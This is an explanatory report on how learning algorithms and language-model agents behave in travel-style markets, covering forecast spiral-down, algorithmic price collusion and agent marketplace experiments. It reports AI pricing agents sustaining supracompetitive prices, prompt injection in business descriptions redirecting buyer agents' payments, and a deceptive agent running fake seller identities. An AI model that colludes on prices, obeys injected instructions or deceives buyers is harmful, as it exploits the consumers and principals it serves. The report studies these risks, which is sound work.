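The learning rule, experience-weighted attraction, comes from research on how people learn to play simple games. A player gives each action a score. After each round, the player multiplies each score by 1 − α and adds what the action would have earned against the other players' current behaviour. The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). α sets how fast the player forgets, and β sets how strongly the player favours high scores. With no forgetting (α = 0), the rule is the exponential version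 of multiplicative weights.

When players' payoffs conflict, learning settles on a single equilibrium only if the forgetting rate α is high enough relative to β. Otherwise it mostly becomes chaotic. In the borderline case, where payoffs are unrelated, α/β must exceed √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.72. This threshold is 1.6 for two players, 5.2 for 11 and 16.5 for 101. As p increases, learning becomes unstable for more combinations of settings, until these include every combination in which payoffs conflict. When payoffs are aligned, learning does settle, but if memory is long there are several possible equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on where they start.

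A long memory makes learning less stable, because forgetting continually pulls a player back towards trying all the actions equally, which damps the swings. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) studied two-player games with the same learning rule and found that any forgetting at all was enough for stability when one player's gain was exactly the other's loss. With three or more players whose payoffs sum to zero, a little forgetting is no longer enough.

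The evidence for large groups comes from a calculation rather than simulations. A game with ten players and ten actions each needs 100 billion random payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate only two to five players. The calculation assumes an unlimited number of actions. Its predicted boundary matched the simulations well for two players with 50 actions each, and less well for five players with four actions each.

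Random payoffs are also a poor description of a hotel market. In a random game, a small change in what others do can alter a player's payoff in any direction. The payoff of an agent looking for a room depends mostly on how many others want the same one. This structure can help a market settle. Palaiopanos and colleagues note that congestion games, in which payoffs depend on how many players choose the same option, always settle if agents switch to a better option one at a time. The result for random games is therefore a reason not to assume that a large market of learning agents will settle, but it doesn't give the probability that a travel market will. Experiments with language-model agents have begun to measure the effect of group size directly.

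In the unstable games, quiet periods alternated with turbulent ones, and some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling. For anyone monitoring such a market, a few calm months would therefore be weak evidence of stability, and the market might still settle after a few turbulent ones.

### A forecast that drives itself down

A single seller with no rivals can also end up with a result that nobody chose. Littlewood's rule for holding back seats requires a forecast of how many people will pay the high fare, and an airline naturally bases it on past high-fare sales. But some people pay the high fare only when the cheap fare has sold out, so those sales depend on how many cheap seats the airline offered. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) showed that an airline that ignores this can drive its own forecast down.

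Suppose a plane has 100 seats, sold at either $205 or $600. Before each flight, 50 bargain hunters and 50 flexible travellers take turns booking. The bargain hunters will pay only $205, while the flexible travellers would pay $600 but prefer the cheaper fare. Ten business travellers, who buy only the $600 fare, book last. For simplicity, assume the airline holds back as many seats for the $600 fare as it sold at that fare on the previous flight.

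The airline starts by holding back 60 seats and offering 40 at $205. Twenty bargain hunters and 20 flexible travellers take those. The other 30 flexible travellers and the 10 business travellers pay $600. The airline records 40 high-fare sales, concludes that it held back too many seats, and holds back 40 next time. More flexible travellers then find a cheap seat, so high-fare sales fall.

| Flight | Seats held back | Sold at $600 | Revenue |
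|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | $32,200 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | $30,300 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | $29,350 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | $28,400 |

The process stops when the airline forecasts 20 high-fare sales and makes exactly 20, so a manager who checked the forecast against sales would find no error. But the airline would earn more, $36,000, if it offered no cheap seats, because each one brings in $205 and loses, on average, half of a $600 sale, or $300.

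An earlier conference version, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), includes a more severe example. The best policy was to hold back 95 of 100 seats. The airline would have held back 70 if it had used its mistaken model of its customers without updating it. When the airline instead updated its decisions from observed sales, the number of seats it held back fell towards the worst possible level in all ten simulated runs. More sales data made the decisions worse because the airline's earlier decisions had shaped that data.

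AI agents could strengthen this effect. A business traveller may now buy an expensive fare out of habit or lack of time, but an agent that checks every fare class would find the cheap one whenever it was open. More customers would then behave like the flexible travellers in the example. Airlines can correct for this by modelling how customers choose between fares, and some may already do so because the effect is well known. The effect hurts the seller, unlike tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement.

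### Markets that work with random traders

In some markets, how the traders think has little effect on the outcome. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that named prices at random. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction on the programs was that buyers could not pay more than the item was worth to them and sellers could not accept less than it cost them. This restriction was enough to bring efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders achieve, close to 100%.

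A market with two buyers and two sellers shows why such a weak restriction is so effective. The buyers value a room at $200 and $120, and the sellers have costs of $80 and $150. The best result is a single trade between the $200 buyer and the $80 seller, with a gain of $120. The restriction rules out a trade between the $120 buyer and the $150 seller, which would lose $30. If trading continues until no profitable trade is left, the worst possible result is that the $120 buyer gets the $80 room and the $200 buyer gets the $150 room, for a total gain of $90. The traders therefore achieve at least 75% of the maximum gain without needing any strategy.

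If this held for travel, a forecaster could largely ignore how the agents work. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes mostly from its structure. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated their results and traced them to an unnoticed assumption about the market's procedure. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* explains that this procedure gave traders repeated chances to draw new random prices. Without those chances, the restriction on traders no longer guaranteed high efficiency, but the double auction still did better than the other sequential procedures tested, which supports the importance of structure.

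The same study found that more intelligent traders did not always make the market more efficient. Learning raised efficiency sharply when the procedure did not let traders draw again, but lowered it slightly when it did. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* likewise found that smart traders could make a market less efficient, and that restricting what they could do improved efficiency.

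High efficiency also does not determine the price. In the tiny market, the best trade creates a gain of $120 whether the buyer pays $85 or $195, but the difference would matter a great deal to a traveller. Economists have disputed whether prices in the random-trader simulations converge.

Airlines and hotels mostly sell at posted prices, not in double auctions. The rule against trading at a loss also constrains agents less in travel. It stops a buyer from paying $200 for a room worth $120, but not from holding a second refundable room, because the hold costs nothing. The near-perfect efficiency of Gode and Sunder's market therefore cannot be assumed for travel, but their point that market rules can improve outcomes without smarter traders still applies. In the earlier example of 600 stranded travellers, a $20 cancellation fee alone removed the whole shortage.

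### What a forecaster would need to know

In the two-flight model, the outcome depends on how strongly agents react to a fare gap, which version of the rule they use and how many there are, so knowing that they prefer cheaper flights is not enough to predict it. A distributor could estimate the strength of the reaction by recording how far bookings move after a known fare change. It would need data from individual rounds, because the long-run averages are the same in a stable market and a chaotic one. For the spiral-down effect, the airline would need to know what customers would have bought if the cheap seats had been closed, which it can learn only by sometimes closing them.

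The forecaster would also need the market's rules in detail, including what a hold costs, when it expires and who gets the next room. Even a rule that appears to do nothing can matter. A price ceiling above the going price has effects in laboratory double auctions, although in theory it should have none. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) reproduced many of these effects with random traders. An emergency cap on air fares might therefore change what people pay even if no fare reached the cap.

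Timing can matter as much as either. If only a random half of the travellers reconsider their flight in each round, the slope at equilibrium becomes 1 − 0.5·a·b(1 − b), which for a = 12 and b = 0.7 is −0.26 instead of −1.52. Starting from 20%, the share on flight A goes to 60%, 72%, 70% and 70%, so the market now settles even though the agents and fares are the same as before.

Old information has the opposite effect. If travellers see fares that are one round out of date, the next gap equals the current gap minus a·b(1 − b) times the previous one. The gaps die out only if a·b(1 − b) is below 1, half the earlier limit. At a = 5 it is 1.05, so the market that reached equilibrium in two rounds would now keep swinging around it. A distributor that stored fares for a few minutes to run fewer searches could cause this without changing any prices.

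On an ordinary day, travellers search and decide at different times. An airport closure makes them all search at once, just as fares start to change faster than stored copies can be updated. A forecast based on ordinary days could therefore fail on the day of the closure, even if the agents and the rules stayed the same.

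## Experiments in which algorithms learn to price against each other

The airline that drove its own forecast down had no rivals. When two sellers react to each other's prices, both can instead earn more through tacit collusion, even if they never communicate. Pricing algorithms have colluded in this way in simulated markets, most of which had only two sellers.

### Why a seller might not undercut

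Suppose two hotels near an airport each charge either $180 or $140 a night, and each occupied room costs the hotel $40. If both charge $180, each sells 50 rooms. A hotel that alone cuts its rate to $140 sells 90. The table gives one hotel's profit for the night:

| | Rival charges $180 | Rival charges $140 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel charges $180 | $7,000 | $2,100 |
| Hotel charges $140 | $9,000 | $5,500 |

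On any single night, a hotel earns more at $140 than at $180, whatever its rival charges, so $140 is the competitive price. Each hotel earns $5,500 at that price, although each would earn $7,000 if both charged $180.

The calculation changes if the hotels compete every night. Undercutting gains $2,000 tonight, but if the rival then drops to $140 as well, each night of the price war costs $1,500 compared with staying at $180. One night of this is too short to deter a cut, but two nights cost $3,000, so staying at $180 is more profitable as long as each hotel expects the other to react.

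The hotels must also care enough about later profits. Let δ be the weight a hotel gives to the next night's profit relative to tonight's. At δ = 0.95, the two-night price war costs 1,500 × (0.95 + 0.95²), or about $2,780, which still outweighs the gain from undercutting. At δ = 0.5, even a permanent war costs only $1,500 in tonight's terms, so undercutting pays. When software changes prices every hour, δ is close to 1 because the next period is only an hour away.

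### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could find such a strategy by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and an action. Here the situation, s, was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period, and the action, a, was the seller's next price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging a in situation s. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

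new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. Suppose a hotel's entries for staying at $180 and for cutting to $140 are both $140,000, the value of earning $7,000 a night forever at δ = 0.95. The hotel cuts its price and earns $9,000 that night. But the rival tends to respond with low prices, so the highest entry in the new situation is only $137,000. With α = 0.15, the entry for cutting becomes 0.85 × 140,000 + 0.15 × (9,000 + 0.95 × 137,000), or about $139,870. The program now rates $180 higher, even though the cut earned more that night.

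The simulated market had two sellers with similar but not identical products. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged about 1.92. Each seller used a program that chose among 15 prices, covering a range slightly wider than 1.47 to 1.92. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. In the main experiment, about 67% of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2% after a million. The programs had no information about demand at the start and could not communicate.

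Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. Over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, the average gain was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% across different learning rates and amounts of experimentation.

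High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited for prices to settle, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both set prices freely again. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. When the settled price was 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut had been large or small. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable overall.

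After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before recovering. This pattern is consistent with punishment, but not with prices simply drifting back to their usual level. The programs also priced close to the competitive level when punishment could not work. With δ reduced to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

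Poor exploration does not explain the high prices in this experiment well. Economists Abada and Lambin have objected that it can cause high prices, because a program that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that undercutting pays. Here, though, the profit gain tended to be highest when the programs experimented extensively and learned slowly. In about half of the main sessions, the strategy each program settled on was a best response to the other's, and the average shortfall from a best response was only 0.2% of profit. However, the programs responded less well to situations they rarely met, so their punishments fell short of the perfectly calculated threats in economic theory.

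The learning rule may matter too. A Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it charged. If it also estimated what its other prices would have earned, it could update many entries at once and might reach a different outcome. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes have made this point. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that just telling Q-learning programs that lower prices sell more can have a substantial effect.

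Training time is a more practical problem. At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Profits began to rise much sooner, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, although not quite to the same level. Only data from real sellers, such as petrol stations and hotels, can show whether firms overcome the long training time.

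### From two sellers to many

The profit gain shrinks as sellers are added:

| Sellers | Entries in each program's table | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 85% |
| 3 | 50,625 | 64% |
| 4 | 759,375 | 56% |

Part of this decline comes from the experiment's setup, because each program had to fill a much larger table at the same rate of experimentation. When Calvano and colleagues allowed more experimentation, the gain with three sellers rose to nearly 75%. Their results stop at four sellers, so they do not show whether the gain would keep falling or level off with more sellers.

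Incentives alone would not rule out collusion among larger groups of sellers. In the simplest textbook market, n sellers offer identical products and share customers equally, and any price cut starts a permanent price war in which nobody profits. Keeping the high price is then at least as profitable as undercutting if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n. At δ = 0.95, collusion is sustainable with up to 20 sellers.

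Learning is the bigger obstacle because, with ten sellers and 15 prices, each program's table would need 15¹¹ entries, about 8.6 trillion. A program could track only the lowest rival price instead, but that might make it harder to distinguish one rival undercutting the others from a general fall in prices.

People also seem to find collusion harder in larger groups. Early laboratory experiments found it often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, although some later experiments found more of it. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2022) compared programs with people in the same simulated market. With two sellers, prices rose or stayed the same as programs replaced people. With three, programs weakened competition when most sellers used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

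These experiments therefore apply better to a route flown by two or three airlines than to a city with 200 hotels. This is true even with thousands of buyers' agents, because this kind of collusion depends on how many sellers have to keep their prices up.

### Sellers that ignore each other

Algorithms can also reach high prices without punishing anyone, and without even using their rivals' prices. In Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, each of two sellers used a program that treated the seller as a monopolist. In its basic form, the program gives every price a score and charges the price with the highest:

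score = average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the program has charged that price. The second term is large for prices the program has rarely charged, so the program keeps going back to them.

In the main simulations, each seller's sales were 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the rival's price. The competitive price was $0.40 and the monopoly price $0.80. Each program observed its profit with random noise. After two million periods, the median price was $0.47 with the most noise and $0.75 with the least.

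With little noise, the programs build up similar records, so they test similar prices at the same time. Hansen and colleagues prove this for two possible prices and no noise. Each program tries each price once in the first two periods. After that, their records are identical, so they always charge the same price. They earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one, so the share of periods with the low price shrinks towards zero.

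When sellers' price trials are correlated, a seller misjudges how customers respond to its own price. If the rival's price stays the same, a seller that raises its price by $0.10 reduces its sales by 0.09 units. If the rival also raises its price by $0.10, the loss is only 0.03 units. A program that ignores the rival will treat this smaller loss as the effect of its own price. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) work through this case in an online appendix. If customers did respond that weakly, the seller's best price would be 0.48 / (2 × 0.3), or $0.80, which equals the monopoly price.

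If its rival kept charging $0.80, a seller that cut its own price to $0.53 would earn a third more. These programs failed to learn this, whereas Calvano's had learned that a price cut would be unprofitable.

The remedies also differ. When Hansen and colleagues gave the sellers a program that chose a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the best price so far, prices stayed at $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level. Calvano's programs also experimented at random but still colluded. Random experimentation can break an accidental correlation, but it does not stop collusion between programs that can see and punish a rival's price cut.

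The simulations covered a very long time. With a new price every 15 minutes, two million periods would take 57 years. Demand in the simulations stayed the same throughout, apart from the noise.

Demand for hotel rooms is noisy, which should help keep sellers' price trials from moving together, but a shared shock could align them again. If every hotel raises its rate after an airport closes and still sells out, software that ignores rivals may overestimate what its guests will pay and repeat the mistake the following week. Nobody has tested this sequence, but something similar may happen in revenue management. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, who also described the spiral-down effect. The paper found that revenue management systems that leave competitors out of their demand estimates may sometimes produce "collusion by mistake".

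### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need the long training, because they are already trained on large amounts of text. Fish and colleagues began their experiments in late 2023 and last updated their paper in August 2026. They had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival sellers in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. They chose GPT-4 because, of the five models they tried, it was the only one that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

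Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, the model received its seller's costs, sales and profits, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The two models could not exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. The profit wording repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The sales wording allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the reminder that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times and looked at the last 50 periods.

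Both versions led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 with the sales wording. With the profit wording, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, the model answered yes 20 times out of 20 under each wording, with or without the hint about sales.

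In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit wording on a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 for a monopolist, which is a profit gain of 43% on Calvano's scale. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

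Wording affects prices so much that these results do not give a single "language-model price". Fish and colleagues also tried wording that described earlier profit as always better than later profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, because a future price war would matter less. The average price was again 1.69, and the models' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as under the sales wording.

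In an auction experiment, changing the wording of the instructions removed almost all of the models' profit. Two models bid for the same item, and in the competitive outcome both would bid its full value and make no profit. The models made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

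It is less clear that the models keep prices high by punishing cuts. When Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model's next price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, although only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars.

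The measured retaliation was small. With the profit wording, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the model's next price was only about 0.01 lower. The same estimates imply that if the rival kept its price down permanently, the model would eventually lower its own by about 0.02. When one seller had the profit wording and the other had the sales wording, the seller with the sales wording charged less and earned more. The models may therefore have kept prices high partly because they overestimated how strongly a rival would respond to a price cut.

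*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that seller agents can drift into keeping prices high with no explicit way to coordinate. Telling the agents not to collude was often not enough when nothing in the market enforced it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines sellers that run on different models, as real sellers may.

Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. These tools could work quite differently from the chat models in the experiments, which read a page of instructions, so the results do not predict those airlines' fares.

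### What travel would change

The simulated sellers could serve any number of customers, but a hotel can run out of rooms. Suppose each hotel in the first example has only 60 rooms. A hotel that cuts its rate to $140 sells 60 rooms instead of 90 and earns $6,000, less than the $7,000 it makes at $180. Neither hotel has a reason to undercut the other, even for one night, so $180 becomes a competitive price that the hotels can keep without any threat. High rates are therefore weak evidence of collusion on a night when an airport closure has filled the town, even if the same software would collude on a quiet night.

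Seats and rooms also expire. If two airlines competed on a single flight date and never again, neither would have to fear a price war after cutting fares in the final hour of sales. Each would expect the other to cut fares then, which would weaken the threat of a price war in the hour before, and so on back to the start of sales. Real airlines compete again the next day and on other routes, so they can still retaliate.

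Airlines and hotels sell many products, which gives them other ways to avoid competing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models with memory divided several product markets between them without communicating. Airlines' software might similarly avoid competing on rivals' strongest routes.

Price cuts are also harder to interpret in travel. A hotel may lower its rate because a tour group has cancelled, and its rivals' software might react as if the hotel were undercutting them. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting shocks to a single seller. When they varied overall demand at random from one period to the next, the profit gain fell from 85% to 80%, or to 70% with larger swings. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, sellers had less information about one another, and falls in demand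 set off price wars just as undercutting did. A shared shock that emptied hotels, such as a travel warning, could therefore push prices down further than the fall in demand alone would.

When Calvano and colleagues had one seller enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. A hotel that sells out has in effect left the market for the night, so shortages might disrupt collusion as well as raise prices.

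The pricing experiments used a demand formula in place of individual buyers. Collusion may persist even if travellers' agents always find the cheapest room. Calvano and colleagues tested something close to this, and when the products were identical, so that customers cared only about price, the profit gain was still above 77%. Real agents could also wait, hold two rooms or bargain, which the formula doesn't allow for. But using agents could make matters worse for travellers. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers, each learning separately, found complementary ways to exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents, and consumers lost out without any agreement between the firms.

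## Experiments with marketplaces full of language-model agents

Besides testing sellers, researchers have built small markets in which language-model agents do the buying. In one, the agents traded their owners' real belongings. Buyers in these markets often accepted the first offer they received, and some groups of sellers undercut one another until most were bankrupt.

### Buyers that take the first offer

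In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft Research with a language-model agent for every customer and business. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

The agents trade through five actions. A customer's agent searches a list of business names and descriptions, sends text messages to the businesses it chooses, and pays for an offer it accepts. A business's agent answers questions and sends offers that list items and prices. Agents on both sides use the fifth action to collect their messages.

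Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The benefit to the customer is:

utility = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with the right amenities gains $12, and one who pays $10 at a restaurant without them loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases.

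In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the agents started with the three best matches for each request. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. As the number of results grew from three to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than 100, but its welfare still fell from 1,700 to 1,350, according to a summary of the project.

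One likely reason is that agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of first-offer acceptance when hiring contractors, and it chose the third offer 13% of the time. When the list of businesses is long, more of the early offers come from poor matches, so an agent that takes the first one does worse.

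The selection rates alone do not prove that customers lost out. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical, and if the competing offers were also alike, customers lost nothing by taking the first. The published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 purchases for each model and type of business. Still, the preference appeared in every model that completed purchases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

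### What a race to answer first would mean for hotels

Bansal and colleagues warn that this preference for the first offer could start an arms race over response speed. Suppose hotels A and B each have 100 free rooms, and each room costs $40 to provide. Agents for 100 travellers message both hotels, and each will pay up to $220. Ninety take the first offer within that limit, and ten wait for both offers and choose the cheaper.

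Hotel A replies faster, so it can charge $220, sell to the 90 and earn $16,200. To win the other ten as well, it would have to cut its price for everyone, and at any price below $202 it would earn less from all 100 guests than it does from the 90. Hotel B can therefore charge just under $202, win the ten and earn about $1,600.

Replying first is worth about $14,600 a night, so hotel B has a strong reason to buy faster software, and hotel A has the same reason to stay ahead. Both pay for speed, and no guest gets a better room. More generally, if c is the cost of a room, v is the most that agents will pay and φ is the share that take the first offer, competition cannot push the price below:

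lowest price = c + φ × (v − c)

If every agent compared offers, the hotels could undercut each other down to $40. If 60% took the first offer, the lowest price would be $148, and if all of them did, it would be $220. Prices can rise this way even if no agent overvalues a room, because the agents that take the first offer their clients can afford together remove most of the hotels' reason to offer a lower one.

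After an airport closes, a race like this would also favour hotels that answer with stored rates and availability, which may be out of date, over hotels that check first.

However, the race depends on offers arriving one at a time. Hotels mostly sell at posted prices, and an agent that queries a booking platform gets many prices together. The agents using leading models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results. A platform that let hotels send individual offers could collect them for a few seconds and release them at once.

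### False claims and fake sellers

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive businesses used prompt injection, text disguised as an instruction to the agent reading it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation tactic. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the milder tactics but was vulnerable to the strongest prompt injection in the restaurant market.

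A hidden instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the other copies, whereas a con artist has to fool each person separately. One hotel could therefore divert thousands of travellers within minutes by putting such an instruction in its description, which would be another form of correlated behaviour.

A dishonest seller can also pretend to be several sellers. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive agent controlled three, six or nine of the sellers, all of which offered poor cars as good ones. Buyers could see each seller's recent ratings. When a fake seller's ratings fell too low, the agent dropped that identity and started a new one with a good reputation.

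The fake sellers took less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them, and 10% to 17% when there were nine. Buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less from everyone, and the number of bids fell from about ten a round to six. Similarly, fake holiday rentals could hurt honest hosts even if few travellers paid for one.

Karten and colleagues then gave buyers instructions, which they call the Skeptical Guardian, to compare the price, the description and the seller's reputation before buying. With six fake sellers, these instructions reduced the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30%.

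### Sellers that undercut each other into bankruptcy

The other market in *Agent Bazaar*, called The Crash, has five language-model sellers offering the same product. About 30 simulated customers arrive each day for a year. Each looks at one, three or five randomly chosen sellers and buys from the cheapest. A seller starts with $500, pays $1 for each unit and $2 a day in overheads, and leaves the market for good if its cash falls below zero. If customers split evenly among the sellers, each seller breaks even at a price of about $1.33.

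Karten and colleagues ran each version three times, for a total of 15 sellers per model. When customers compared three sellers, 13 of the 15 run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt. They had undercut one another until they sold below cost, and the remaining sellers then raised the price to $3.42. Ten of the 15 run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, and the final price was $3.69. None of the 15 run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their price settled at $1.94.

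At least until the rivals have gone, this is the opposite of the high prices in most of the seller-only pricing games. Karten and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which competing language-model firms formed what amounted to price cartels. Language-model sellers can therefore set prices too high or too low, depending partly on the model.

The failures became more common when customers compared more sellers. When customers could see all five prices, more than 65% of sellers went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had instructions to keep their prices above cost. The simulation's rules partly explain this result. If every customer sees every price and the products are identical, the cheapest seller can take all the sales, leaving the other four with none, however sensible their prices are.

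Sellers also could not stop trading until a price war ended, because the simulation taxed 5% of their cash each day. A seller that bought and sold nothing would go bankrupt in 51 days. Real hotels differ in location and quality, and the cheapest one fills up, which leaves guests for the others. A wave of hotel bankruptcies is therefore much less likely than in the simulation. Airlines flying the same route are more like the simulated sellers, since they sell similar seats and have had ruinous fare wars without any AI agents.

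### Scoring and training the agents

Karten and colleagues use the term "Stabilizing Firm" for a firm instructed never to sell below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. At each step, it also reviews the moments when it and the market did best. When each customer looked at only one seller, having three Stabilizing Firms out of five was enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or less with all three models. When customers compared three sellers, all five firms in the Gemini market had to be Stabilizing Firms to stay within that limit.

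Karten and colleagues next trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to high scores. They trained it in both markets against unchanging copies of the original model. Before training, none of the ordinary sellers that competed with it survived. Afterwards 68% did, because its steady price stopped the undercutting. In the used-car market, the share of fake sellers it detected rose only from 88% to 92%.

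To compare models, they propose an Economic Alignment Score. They call an agent economically aligned if it helps keep the market stable and protects people from exploitation and fraud. With every quantity scaled from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = ¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + m + p]

Here b is the bankruptcy rate, v is how much prices fluctuate, d is the share of fake sellers that buyers detect, f is the share of purchases that are fraudulent, m is the market's survival rate, and p is profit. The trained model scored 0.79, up from 0.47 before training and the highest of 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38.

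The formula leaves out the price customers pay. Sellers that colluded on a high, steady price would rarely go bankrupt and earn large profits, so they could get nearly full marks on everything except fraud. An instruction not to follow rivals' price cuts could also help keep prices high if every seller adopted it. The score works as a warning of collapse, but a travel regulator would also need to measure fares.

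Karten and colleagues found that economic alignment scores do not rise with model size, and they conclude that alignment is unrelated to general capability. Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.57, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion, scored 0.18. But size is a poor measure of capability, because a small recent model can outperform a large old one. Comparing the scores with results on reasoning tests would test this conclusion more directly. Still, the results show that a buyer cannot assume a larger model will be a safer trader.

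The trained model's lead also comes from the markets used to train it. Karten and colleagues have not tested the model against rivals that keep adapting, and their simulation leaves out correlated demand, which a shared shock would produce.

### Market rules and bargaining skill

Market rules that work well for human traders may work less well for language models. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments with language-model agents in place of people. Compared with human markets, prices approached equilibrium more slowly or not at all, and the market was less efficient. Even Gode and Sunder's random traders had come close to full efficiency.

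*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared free negotiation with formal procedures that pair participants according to their stated preferences. The agents came closer to the result the designer wanted when the procedure was strategy-proof, meaning nobody could gain by misstating their preferences. The markets were small, and some of the rules may have been too complicated for the agents to follow.

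In a bargaining market, the result also depends on who has the better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's employees each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent for each person posted listings and negotiated in Slack, a workplace chat program, without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that left an employee with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

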